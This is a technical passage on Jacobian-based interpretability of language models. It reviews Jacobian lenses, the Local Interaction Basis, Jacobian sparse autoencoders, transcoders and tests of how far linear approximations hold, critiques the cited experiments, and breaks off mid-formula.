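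In Ouro, the lens to the final layer showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, they could read "Italy" from the second loop on. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token, and each new loop appears to recompute the intermediate concepts. Swaps therefore worked better when they covered all the remaining loops, succeeding in 38% of trials for loops two to four, compared with 21% for the second loop alone. An unreadable early layer in an ordinary transformer could likewise contain concepts that a lens with a nearer target would reveal.

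The number of directions removed also matters. Removing one concept's direction in Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten directions left only six correct. Removing ten random token directions did little harm. A null result from removing a single direction is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter.

Wang and Reid argue that the lens misses content that isn't influencing the next token, because the Jacobian measures only influence. I think this is too strong. The average includes effects on later tokens, and it is computed from other texts, so it doesn't change when a concept has no effect in the current prompt. The Spanish passage is a counterexample, since "Spanish" appeared in the readout even when swapping it had no effect. I expect the lens to miss content stored in directions that rarely have a consistent effect on outputs in any text, which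 may be why it missed the line lengths.

### Variables without the computation

One objection to the J-lens is that it shows which variables are present but not how the model computes them. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps, and patching experiments by Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these values at about the depths where they appear. But the lens doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, saying they haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

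The lens is still informative despite this objection, because the order of intermediate results rules out some algorithms. A model that retrieved 49 from memory would not need 21 or 42, and the swap from "spider" to "ant" shows that later layers use the concept as an input. But different mechanisms can produce the same sequence of readouts. In Huginn, "Tokyo" stays readable through all 16 repetitions on a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. The model could be storing the answer in memory or recomputing it from the prompt, since an encoding of the prompt is fed back in at every repetition. When Wang and Reid replaced that encoding partway through with the one for a different prompt, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations they tried, even when the replacement began at the twelfth repetition. The model was therefore recomputing the answer,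 which the readouts alone could not have shown.

The computation is missing because the lens averages Jacobians over general text. The step from "spider" to "8" depends on a prompt that asks about legs, so it appears in the Jacobians of such prompts but mostly disappears from the average. Studying that step requires Jacobians at individual inputs and sub-networks shorter than half a model.

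## Finding coordinates in which the Jacobian is sparse

The step from "spider" to "8" would be easier to read from a layer's Jacobian if each output depended on only a few inputs. In the raw coordinates of the residual stream, nearly every entry of the matrix is non-zero, so in a model of width 4,096, each output depends on nearly all of the 4,096 inputs.

Some of this density may come from the coordinates rather than the computation. For example, the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has no zero entries. If we describe the inputs and outputs by their components along (1, 1) and (1, −1), it becomes diagonal, with diagonal entries 3 and 1, so each output depends on only one input.

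Such coordinates always exist for a single Jacobian, because the singular value decomposition makes any matrix diagonal, even a random one. Sparsity at one input is therefore not evidence of structure in the network. The hard part is finding coordinates that work for many inputs at once. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) also becomes diagonal in the coordinates above, with entries 3 and −1. But if the Jacobian at a third input has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), no choice of perpendicular axes makes all three matrices diagonal. The coordinates also have to suit neighbouring layers, since one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

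### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis is a way to choose coordinates for every layer of a network. Bushnaq and colleagues start at the last layer, where they use the principal components, and work backwards. At each earlier layer, they take these steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and find the principal components.
2. Drop the components with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1. This is known as whitening.
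3. For each input, compute the Jacobian from the whitened activations to the next layer's features, which already have their final coordinates.
4. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors. These are the eigenvectors of the average of JᵀJ.
5. Use these vectors as the new axes, drop those with almost no gain, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its gain.

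The new coordinates of an activation x are

Λ^½ V D^−½ U (x − μ),

where the rows of U are the principal components, D holds their variances, the rows of V are the eigenvectors from step 4, and Λ holds their eigenvalues.

After whitening, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the Jacobian alone determines the axes. The last multiplication gives each coordinate a standard deviation equal to its typical effect on the next layer. In the earlier example, the gradients after whitening are 0.1 for direction A and 1 for direction B. If the two directions affect different outputs, B comes first, with 100 times the variance of A.

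The singular vectors separate directions with large gains from directions with small ones, but none of these steps directly optimizes for a sparse Jacobian. Bushnaq and colleagues note that using singular vectors gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but they have no proof for many inputs and call their choice a guess.

The running example, f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1, 2x_1² + 5x_2), shows how the guess can fail. With standard normal inputs, the average of JᵀJ is 25 times the identity matrix, so the method could return any pair of perpendicular axes. In the original axes, the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4x_1, 5), so one entry is zero at every input. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the Jacobian has almost no zeros.

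To measure sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph with an edge between each pair of features in neighbouring layers. They compute each edge's weight using integrated gradients, combined over the dataset as a root mean square. They then cut the weakest edges by recomputing each feature with some of its inputs set to zero, and count how many edges must remain for the network to keep its performance.

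### Results on two small tasks

The first test used one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. These models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so each feature should ideally contain only one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds and compared the new basis with principal components.

| Measure, over five models | Principal components | Local Interaction Basis |
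|---|---|---|
| Apparently unused features in the middle layer | 14 | 3 |
| Leading features with over 90% of their variance at one frequency | 68 | 74 |
| The same count without the fifth model | 63 | 61 |
| Models in which this basis needs fewer edges across attention | 0 | 5 |
| Models in which this basis needs fewer edges across the MLP | 2 | 3 |

The first row is the clearest success. Bushnaq and colleagues manually checked the 25 leading features of each model's middle layer, between attention and the MLP, for features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. The count is rough, and a method that ranks features by their effect on the next layer should do well on this test, but the result still confirms that activations in this layer vary in some directions that later layers ignore. The other rows are less encouraging, since the advantage in single-frequency features comes entirely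 from one model and the edges across the MLP are sparser in only three of the five models.

The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The five networks were MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and they classified 47–48% of the images correctly, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. In all five, the new basis needed fewer edges between every pair of layers than the principal component basis did. In the network shown in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value.

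In each layer, one direction carried almost all of the information about whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle, while principal components spread it over several directions. In the last layer, this direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other.

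However, the label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To check whether the remaining variance had another function, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for the image's true group. This raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Some increase in accuracy is unsurprising because the experimenters gave the network part of the answer, but the size of the increase is more informative. The network puts 88.2% of images in the right group, and its accuracy on those images is 47.6/88.2, or about 54%. If correcting the group let it do as well on the remaining images, we would expect an overall accuracy of about 54%. The intervention seems to have corrected the group without damaging anything else, which suggests that the other 46% of the variance was mostly noise.

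### Failure on GPT2-small

In a middle layer of GPT2-small, the method's first four directions tracked the token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. The other directions were hard to interpret. For one of them, most of the top examples were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and the most negative were mainly the token "cos", but neither label predicted the examples in between. Principal components gave similar results, so the rotation based on the Jacobian did not make the features easier to interpret.

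The edges were not much sparser either. In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could cut 80–95% of the edges across attention and MLP layers before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more cuts, but the results were noisy. In a graph with 768 features on each side, removing 90% of the edges would still leave each feature with about 77 inputs on average.

The amount of data may partly explain the GPT2-small result. The Jacobians for that model were computed from 512,000 tokens. On a much smaller language model trained on children's stories, where 10 million tokens were used, the new basis was consistently sparser than principal components across attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues did not repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data because they thought that even a similar improvement would leave the graph too dense to be useful.

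They suspect the more basic problem is that a basis can't have more directions than the space has dimensions. A network may represent more features than dimensions if few of them are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. For example, a two-dimensional activation could represent three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, later layers can distinguish them, but no pair of axes gives each feature its own coordinate.

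A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by using more directions than dimensions (an overcomplete set). Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers called latents, only a few of which are non-zero. Its decoder reconstructs x by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adding the results. In the example, an SAE with three latents could represent the activation (2, 0) by setting the first latent to 2 and the others to zero.

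### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Ordinary SAEs make activations sparse, but they don't ensure that each latent after a layer depends on only a few latents before it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add this requirement for MLPs. They place one SAE at the MLP's input x and another at its output y, and consider the function that decodes the input latents, runs the original MLP and encodes the result. If J is the Jacobian of this function, the two SAEs minimise

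MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|.

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions x̂ and ŷ. The third penalises connections between latents, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and k is the number of latents that each SAE keeps at a token. It uses absolute values because penalising them favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For instance, the rows (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 2 and 1.41.

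The obvious way to compute this penalty is far too expensive. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the Jacobians have about a trillion entries. But each SAE keeps only its k largest latents at a token and sets the others to zero, so at most k × k entries can be non-zero. With k = 32, this leaves 1,024 entries per token instead of about a billion. They come from the formula

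J_active = E W_2 D W_1 F,

where F contains the decoder directions of the active input latents, E contains the encoder weights of the active output latents, and W_2 D W_1 is the MLP's own Jacobian.

On Pythia-70m, the smallest language model studied, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, while training one ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty added only about 6 minutes.

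Farnik and colleagues then varied λ on Pythia-410m. Increasing λ made the Jacobian sparser and the reconstructions less accurate. The best compromise was around λ = 0.5. Compared with ordinary SAEs, far fewer entries of the Jacobian exceeded 0.01 at this value, and replacing the activations with reconstructions increased the model's loss only slightly more. In tests on the smaller models, larger values of λ mainly made the reconstruction of the MLP's output less accurate. Automated interpretability scores for the latents were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

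The number of entries above 0.01 could also fall because all entries had shrunk. Farnik and colleagues checked this on Pythia-70m with norms that give different weight to large entries. Shrinking the whole Jacobian reduces all the norms by the same factor, whereas making it sparser reduces the norms that reflect every entry and leaves those that mostly reflect the largest entries about the same. They found mainly the second pattern, with a little shrinking. Training also makes shrinking difficult because it fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, so smaller output latents would make the reconstruction too small.

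It is less clear what the connections mean. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m links an input latent and an output latent that are both active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't". We can tell from this that the MLP responds to a recognisable pattern, but not what the MLP computes from it. Farnik and colleagues found most of the strongest pairs interpretable, but considered interpreting them properly a difficult problem for future work.

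### The control with random weights

Jacobian SAEs are flexible, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions for Pythia-410m, and their training rewards sparse connections. They might therefore find sparse connections in any function of this shape, including an untrained one. Earlier in 2025, Heap and colleagues had raised a similar concern about ordinary SAEs, finding that they get roughly the same interpretability scores on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one.

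Farnik and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of SAE on a copy of the model with re-initialised weights. The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained model, even with ordinary SAEs. The penalty also produced a larger relative improvement in the trained model than in the random one. If the method were only imposing sparsity, we would expect similar results in both models, so the difference is evidence that training creates some of the structure.

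However, this control again counts entries above fixed thresholds. If training merely weakened the MLP's response, every entry would shrink and fewer would exceed the threshold. The check with norms doesn't address this, because it compared the two kinds of SAE with each other rather than the trained model with the random one. A measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the share of the Jacobian's total size held by its largest 5% of entries, would rule out this explanation. Re-initialising the whole model also changes the activations that reach the MLP, so the SAEs have different data to reconstruct. Replacing only the weights of the MLP under study would keep its inputs the same.

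### Cutting the connections

If the Jacobian captures the important connections, removing the others should not change what the model does. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCALAR* on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They used integrated gradients to rank the connections between two SAEs, removed the weakest ones step by step, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means that fewer connections are needed to preserve the predictions.

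Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary SAEs when the scores were summed over all four MLPs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, although both scores there were very small, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect they had tuned λ badly.

This advantage is much smaller than the counts of Jacobian entries suggest, partly because the score also rises when the SAEs reconstruct activations poorly. The accuracy that Jacobian SAEs give up therefore worsens their score. That seems fair, since a sparse graph of an inaccurate copy is less useful. A result from such a small model may not carry over to larger ones.

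### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of translating its inputs and outputs. It is a wider MLP that learns to produce the original's output from the original's input, while only a few of its hidden units, called features, are active at any token. Each feature reads the input along one encoder direction and writes along one decoder direction. The transcoder's Jacobian is therefore a sum of simple terms, one for each active feature:

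J_transcoder = Σ slope_i × decoder_i × encoder_iᵀ.

According to Farnik and colleagues, a transcoder feature indicates that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE indicates which few input features an output feature depends on. They consider these kinds of information too different for a meaningful numerical comparison.

Jacobian SAEs keep the original MLP between encoder and decoder, so their Jacobian is the MLP's own in new coordinates, apart from reconstruction errors. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its Jacobian describes the replacement, which could produce similar outputs in a different way.

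*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures how well the two Jacobians agree by treating each matrix as one long vector and computing the cosine of the angle between them. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, the cosine was only about 0.3. At that value, even the best rescaling of one matrix accounts for about 9% (0.3²) of the squared size of the other.

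This figure may understate how well transcoders match the MLP. A transcoder is trained only on activations that occur in the data, so nothing forces it to match the MLP's response along directions in which activations hardly vary. The cosine gives those directions the same weight as any others. Whitening the activations first, as in the Local Interaction Basis, would give more weight to realistic changes in the activations.

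Most of the agreement came from features that closely resembled single neurons of the original MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the directions of the same neuron. On their own, these features matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder, while the other features together reached a cosine of only about 0.05. Keeping the most active neurons of the original MLP did as well or better in late layers.

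Other tests support the same conclusion. When two transcoders differed only in their random seed, most features in one had no close match in the other. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each of the MLP's neurons twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. In one of the two training setups, many of the features that did not resemble neurons had stayed close to their random starting directions.

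Transcoders can still be useful. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, a transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. In a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", transcoder features separated the colour from the unrelated things that the same neurons respond to. But a feature that people find meaningful may describe the MLP's computation poorly, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these additional concepts.

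### Gated MLPs

The fast formula for Jacobian SAEs applies to plain MLPs, but most recent language models use gated ones. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy. The algebra is fairly easy, because one replaces W_2 D W_1 with the gated MLP Jacobian given earlier, and the k × k shortcut still works.

Whether the result would be sparse is a separate question. A plain neuron always reads the input along the same direction, but a gated neuron's reading direction changes with the input. Its output is SiLU(g)u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x. If g is large and positive, this is approximately gu, with gradient

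u w_gate + g w_up.

The relative sizes of g and u determine which direction the neuron responds to, so a Jacobian SAE might need different connections for different inputs even when the same neuron is responsible.

The problem is smaller for strongly active neurons. If w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and equally long, the output for inputs of a given length is largest when u = g, where the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. It is most negative when u = −g, where the gradient points along w_up − w_gate. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two features with one reading direction each.

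Gates may also spread a computation over more neurons. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) measures how strongly small transformers rely on individual neurons. On a task of adding 7 to a number, a gated MLP scored 0.07 and a plain one about 0.45, and halving the plain MLP's width did not change its score. On modular addition, with almost equal numbers of parameters, gated MLPs scored 0.17 and plain ones 0.34. These are toy tasks, and the large gated models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied do contain useful individual neurons, so these results don't prove that sparse coordinates are harder to find in gated models.

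Another possibility is to use only a few matrices on each input, rather than to make the entries of each matrix sparse. The Mixture of Decoders in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) keeps the MLP's hidden units, gated or not, and passes them through a weighted sum of linear maps, Σ a_n W_nᵀ, with sparse weights a_n. A reader would then need to know which maps are active on an input, but each map could still be dense.

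### Attention and several layers

The k × k shortcut is less effective for attention because each output position depends on many input positions. With k = 32, a 512-token text has 131,328 pairs of positions and about 134 million possible connections between them. Bushnaq and colleagues use random signs to avoid computing every pair, but this method estimates sums of squares, so it doesn't work directly for a penalty on absolute values.

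Freezing the attention pattern would help, because the connection from input latent j at position t to output latent i at position s would be the attention weight A(s, t) times a fixed number, e_i W_O W_V d_j, where d_j is the decoder direction of the input latent and e_i is the encoder direction of the output latent. The penalty could act on one matrix of these numbers per head. This would encourage sparsity in what a head copies, but not in how its attention pattern is computed.

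Normalisation creates all-to-all interactions, which are an obstacle even for a single MLP block. To extend Jacobian SAEs to blocks with a skip connection, Fillingham and colleagues replaced the toy model's normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately, and fine-tuned the model to work with it. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention.

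The Staircase SAE is an alternative that does not use the Jacobian. The skip connection carries many features through a layer unchanged, but two separately trained SAEs may divide up these features differently, which creates connections that aren't in the model. A Staircase SAE therefore lets each layer use all the latents of earlier layers plus a new group of its own. In practice, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier layers.

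Fillingham and colleagues report that Staircase SAEs improve on ordinary SAEs by 63% across transformer blocks, but only after dividing each score by the number of possible connections. Without this division, Staircase SAEs were 29% worse. The two figures differ because staircase pairs have more possible connections. At the last block, a staircase pair has four groups of latents before the block and five after it, so it has 20 times as many possible connections as a pair with one group on each side. Its undivided score was 2.3 times as high as that of ordinary SAEs, but dividing by 20 turns this into an 89% improvement. The undivided score is more relevant to someone who wants a graph with few edges to read.

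Cross-layer transcoders extend ordinary transcoders by letting a feature read at one layer and write to the outputs of several MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two fairly narrow ones and found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suspect that the connections between layers are not faithful to the original model, but describe the result as preliminary.

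### Why the two methods had different results

The most important difference between the Local Interaction Basis and Jacobian SAEs is probably that Jacobian SAEs use overcomplete coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than those in their own basis. Penalising the Jacobian did not make SAE latents more interpretable, and the Jacobian-based rotation did not make directions in GPT2-small more interpretable than principal components. In both cases, the Jacobian affected the connections between features more than the features themselves.

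The methods also have different objectives. The singular value decomposition produces a fixed rotation that sorts directions by gain, and any sparsity is a by-product. Jacobian SAEs learn their directions while minimising a measure of density. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra latents, one could train an ordinary change of basis, with no more coordinates than dimensions, to minimise the same penalty. If this made the Jacobians of GPT2-small much sparser, the lack of sparsity under the singular value decomposition would be due to the choice of rotation rather than the number of directions.

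A third difference makes the sparsity figures hard to compare. The Local Interaction Basis produces one graph for the whole dataset, in which an edge is strong if it matters on enough inputs. A Jacobian SAE has at most 1,024 connections at a single token, and these connections change from token to token. In a sample of 10,000 documents, the typical pair of latents in Pythia-410m that was ever active together had a non-zero connection at only six tokens. A graph of all such pairs would be enormous, so the Jacobian SAE gives a short explanation of what the MLP does at each token but not of the MLP as a whole.

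A network's Jacobian can be dense even in coordinates where the Jacobian of the system it models is sparse. In *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), MLPs learned to predict the next state of simulated robots whose true equations of motion have sparse Jacobians in the coordinates the MLPs received. Training made the MLPs' Jacobians sparser, but they remained far denser than the true ones, even when the training loss included the true Jacobian. The experiment counted only entries below 10⁻⁶ as zero, which is strict for a trained network. Still, a network can evidently predict a sparse system through many small dependencies that the system doesn't have, and a faithful description of the network would have to include them.

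## Testing how far a linear description reaches

A near-zero entry in a Jacobian means that a small change in one quantity hardly affects another. A large change may still have an effect, and many of the changes researchers care about, such as the difference between two prompts, are large. A few extra forward passes can show whether the Jacobian also describes the effects of these larger changes.

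### The step-size test

To test a Jacobian J at an input x:

1. Choose a direction v of length one and a range of step sizes a.
2. Run the sub-network at x + av to get the actual change, f(x + av) − f(x).
3. Compute the predicted change, aJv.
4. Divide the length of the difference between the two by the length of the actual change. This is the relative error.
5. Plot the relative error against a, and mark on the same axis how far apart real activations are.

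Without the mark in step 5, readers can't judge whether an error on the plot matters. An error of 5% at a = 1 is reassuring if real activations differ by about 1 in that direction, but almost irrelevant if they differ by 100.

For a smooth function, the prediction error grows with the square of the step, while the actual change grows in proportion to the step. The relative error therefore starts at zero and at first rises in proportion to a. In the running example at (1, 0), it is 2% for the change (0.1, 0.1) and 18% for (1, 1). If the curve goes up again at very small steps, rounding is the likely cause.

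How far the linear description holds also depends on the direction of the step. The three-unit ReLU network at (2, 1) is exactly linear along (1, 1) for steps of any length. Along (−1, 1) it is linear only up to a step of 0.71, where the third neuron switches off, and at a step of 1.41 the linear description has a relative error of 45%.

### Which directions to test

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. Two unrelated activations are then about 90 apart, because the differences add up over all dimensions. Along any single direction fixed in advance, they typically differ by only about 1.4. Moving 90 from one activation towards the other therefore ends at a real activation, but moving that far in a random direction ends far from anything the model computes. The mark on the axis should be the full distance for a direction between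 two data points, and the typical variation along v for any other direction.

Random directions are useful for checking code and studying noise, but they can make a linear description look better than it is. If a few large gains dominate J, a random direction has almost no overlap with the input directions they amplify, so the sub-network barely responds. Principal components can make the description look worse than it is, because activations vary a lot along them and realistic steps are therefore long. Moving from one data point toward another changes many features at once. Moving along a feature direction, such as the decoder direction of an SAE latent, isolates one supposed feature, and the realistic step size is the latent's usual value.

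In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the residual stream of GPT-2 small near the start of the network, at the last token of ten-token texts, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A step towards another real activation affected the predictions at shorter distances than a step in a random direction.

Lee (2024) later found a flaw in some of the comparison directions from that work, which involved subtracting the original activation. Moving a fraction t of the way from the original activation x to b gives (1 − t)x + tb, so the effect could come from removing part of x or adding part of b. Lee proposed random directions that don't use the original activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim report that the effect of SAE reconstruction errors no longer seemed abnormally large when compared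 with these directions. They also found that the feature directions of SAEs with fewer active latents had larger effects.

### Saturation

The sigmoid is a simple case in which the test fails badly. At x = 6 its output is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. The table shows what happens when x moves away from 6.

| New value of x | Actual change | Predicted change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | −0.00026 | −0.00025 | 5% |
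| 5 | −0.0042 | −0.0025 | 42% |
| 4 | −0.0155 | −0.0049 | 68% |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.015 | 97% |
| 12 | +0.0025 | +0.015 | 500% |

Moving x to 0 changes the output by 0.50, but the slope predicts a change of 0.015, which is 34 times too small. The output is close to 1 because x is large, and increasing x further can't raise it much. The slope is therefore small, and judging by it alone, we would wrongly conclude that the output hardly depends on x.

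The relative error in the last column levels off near 100% when the predicted change is negligible compared with the actual one, but it has no upper limit when the prediction is too large. A curve that flattens out just below 100% is therefore a typical sign of saturation. The test needs steps in both directions because the slope in the table underestimates the effect of decreasing x and overestimates the effect of increasing it.

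### The linearity of Jacobian SAEs

The penalty in a Jacobian SAE makes derivatives small, so its sparse connections are only meaningful if small derivatives imply small effects. Farnik and colleagues tested this on pairs of latents, one before an MLP and one after it, that were active at the same token. They subtracted 1 from the input latent, kept the others fixed, and compared the size of the change in the output latent with the Jacobian entry. The median value of the input latents was 2.5, so this step was substantial. In Pythia-410m, the two numbers nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

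Most of these matches are probably easy ones. In the same layer, the Jacobian entry of a typical pair had an average size of about 0.0007. The mean over all pairs was 0.0019, so fewer than one pair in five can have an average entry above 0.01. These figures count each pair once, however often it is active. For most pairs, then, the Jacobian correctly predicts almost no change. If a match means coming within some fixed distance of the actual change, predicting zero for every pair would also score highly.

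In Pythia-70m, 2.5% of pairs failed to match, and most of these had a Jacobian entry near zero but a large actual change. In these pairs, the input latent was close to a value at which the output latent jumps, and subtracting 1 from it made the output latent drop to zero. The MLP is continuous, so the jump must come from the output SAE's limit of 32 active latents.

A small share of failures can thus account for most of the change. Suppose each matching pair changes its output latent by 0.0019 and each failing pair by 1. Among 1,000 pairs, the 977 matches would add up to a change of about 1.9 and the 23 failures to 23. The Jacobian would correctly describe 97.7% of the pairs but miss more than 90% of the total change. The real proportion could be quite different, and weighting each pair by the size of its effect would give the actual figure.

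Farnik and colleagues also varied each input latent from 0 to at least 5 and recorded the full response curve. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% had other shapes. This is better evidence because it covers the range over which the latents vary. The share of straight lines was higher than with ordinary SAEs, so some of the linearity comes from the choice of coordinates.

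Both tests change one latent at a time, which can hide interactions. For example, the product ab is linear in a and in b separately. At a = 3 and b = 2, its gradient correctly predicts that the product falls by 2 if we subtract 1 from a, and by 3 if we subtract 1 from b. If we subtract 1 from both, the gradient predicts a fall of 5, but the product falls by only 4. Two different prompts usually differ in many latents, so a test of realistic changes should change several at once.

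### Layers that undo the previous layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* applies the step-size test to whole transformer layers. In five of the seven model families it covers, each layer's update to the residual stream tends to point partly against the previous layer's update. The average cosine between successive updates is about −0.2, while the average between updates from different tokens is close to zero. The pattern is absent at the start of training and emerges gradually.

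The study uses the Jacobian of a layer's update, excluding the skip connection, to find out what the layer undoes. It first tests how far this linear approximation stays accurate by moving the layer's input along the previous layer's update. The step size α is a fraction of that update, from −0.5 to 0.5. Over 46 Jacobians from Llama 3.1 8B, the relative error was around 5% for steps below 0.1. The listed steps were multiples of 0.1, so this figure presumably comes from steps of exactly ±0.1. If the error grows in proportion to the step, it would be about 25% at 0.5. Removing the previous layer's update completely takes a step of −1, which is outside the tested range.

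The study then uses the symmetrised Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular and whose eigenvalues are real. An eigenvalue of −1 means that if the previous layer adds one unit along the eigenvector, this layer's response contains minus one unit along the same direction. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, compared with about half for a random matrix. For the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous update was largest, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near +0.5. When successive layers did not oppose each other, the eigenvalues formed a single cluster near 0. Opposing layers therefore seem to cancel the previous update along some directions and reinforce it along others, rather than shrink the whole update.

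The symmetrised Jacobian omits everything the layer writes in other directions, so it doesn't justify the study's interpretation that the next layer entirely reverses the features with eigenvalues near −1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5) has a symmetrised form with eigenvalues 2 and −1. The matrix maps the eigenvector for −1, (1, −1), to (−2.5, −0.5), and adding the skip connection gives (−1.5, −1.5). The component along (1, −1) has disappeared, but a longer one along (1, 1) has replaced it. A layer could therefore appear to delete information that it moves to another direction. The 50 eigenvectors also accounted for only slightly more than 15% of the variance of the previous update.

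Interventions give firmer evidence that a layer corrects the previous layer's update. When the experimenters rescaled that update to between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with it. When they removed the update, the next layer in the early part of the network often pushed in the missing direction instead. The correction weakened for much larger updates, so a Jacobian taken at the normal size would overestimate it there.

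### Plateaus in activation space

A single layer's response to changes in its input can be fairly well-behaved even if the whole model's response is not. *Activation Plateaus*, a post from a 2025 research fellowship, describes a common pattern in which the output barely changes for most of the way as one gradually moves the activations from those of one text to those of another, and then changes suddenly.

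*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers took the residual stream activations after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, A and B for short, and ran the rest of the model on A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They measured how far the final activation moved from its value at α = 0, as a share of the total distance.

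The curve was flat at both ends with a steep jump between them for dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The curve was nearly straight for similar prompts, such as two sentences about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust". Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Patching after the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves, but a clear jump remained.

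For small α, the distance moved is α|J(B − A)|, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers at A. The curve's starting slope is therefore the distance the Jacobian predicts for fully replacing A with B. If the curve starts flat, the Jacobian predicts almost no effect even though the replacement changes the model's prediction, which is the same problem as with the sigmoid but in thousands of dimensions.

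Most of the jump must come from training rather than normalisation, because randomly initialised models, which also use normalisation, gave nearly straight curves. Normalisation does make the middle of the curve steeper. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the direction of the mixture turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts share a region. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Untrained models, which have no stable regions, also produce a straight curve. Dividing by the total distance also hides how far the output moved, which is needed to tell whether two prompts share a region.

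The regions seem to be much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU-like network has a constant Jacobian. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign while a mixture crossed a single boundary between regions. Counting these sign changes is a poor way to estimate how far a description holds, because the output can stay nearly constant through many of them.

These results don't carry over to every model or starting activation. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The steering study that reported favourable results for reused Jacobians took many of its measurements from Gemma-2-2B, so reused Jacobians may work less well in other models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that activations assembled from SAE latents lack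 the plateaus that surround real ones. A step-size test that starts from a synthetic activation could therefore overstate how sensitive the model is at real inputs.

### Averaging along a path

When one Jacobian fails, the simplest remedy is to average the Jacobians along the line between two inputs, as integrated gradients does for a single output. If J̄ is this average for the line from x to y, then

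f(y) − f(x) = J̄(y − x)

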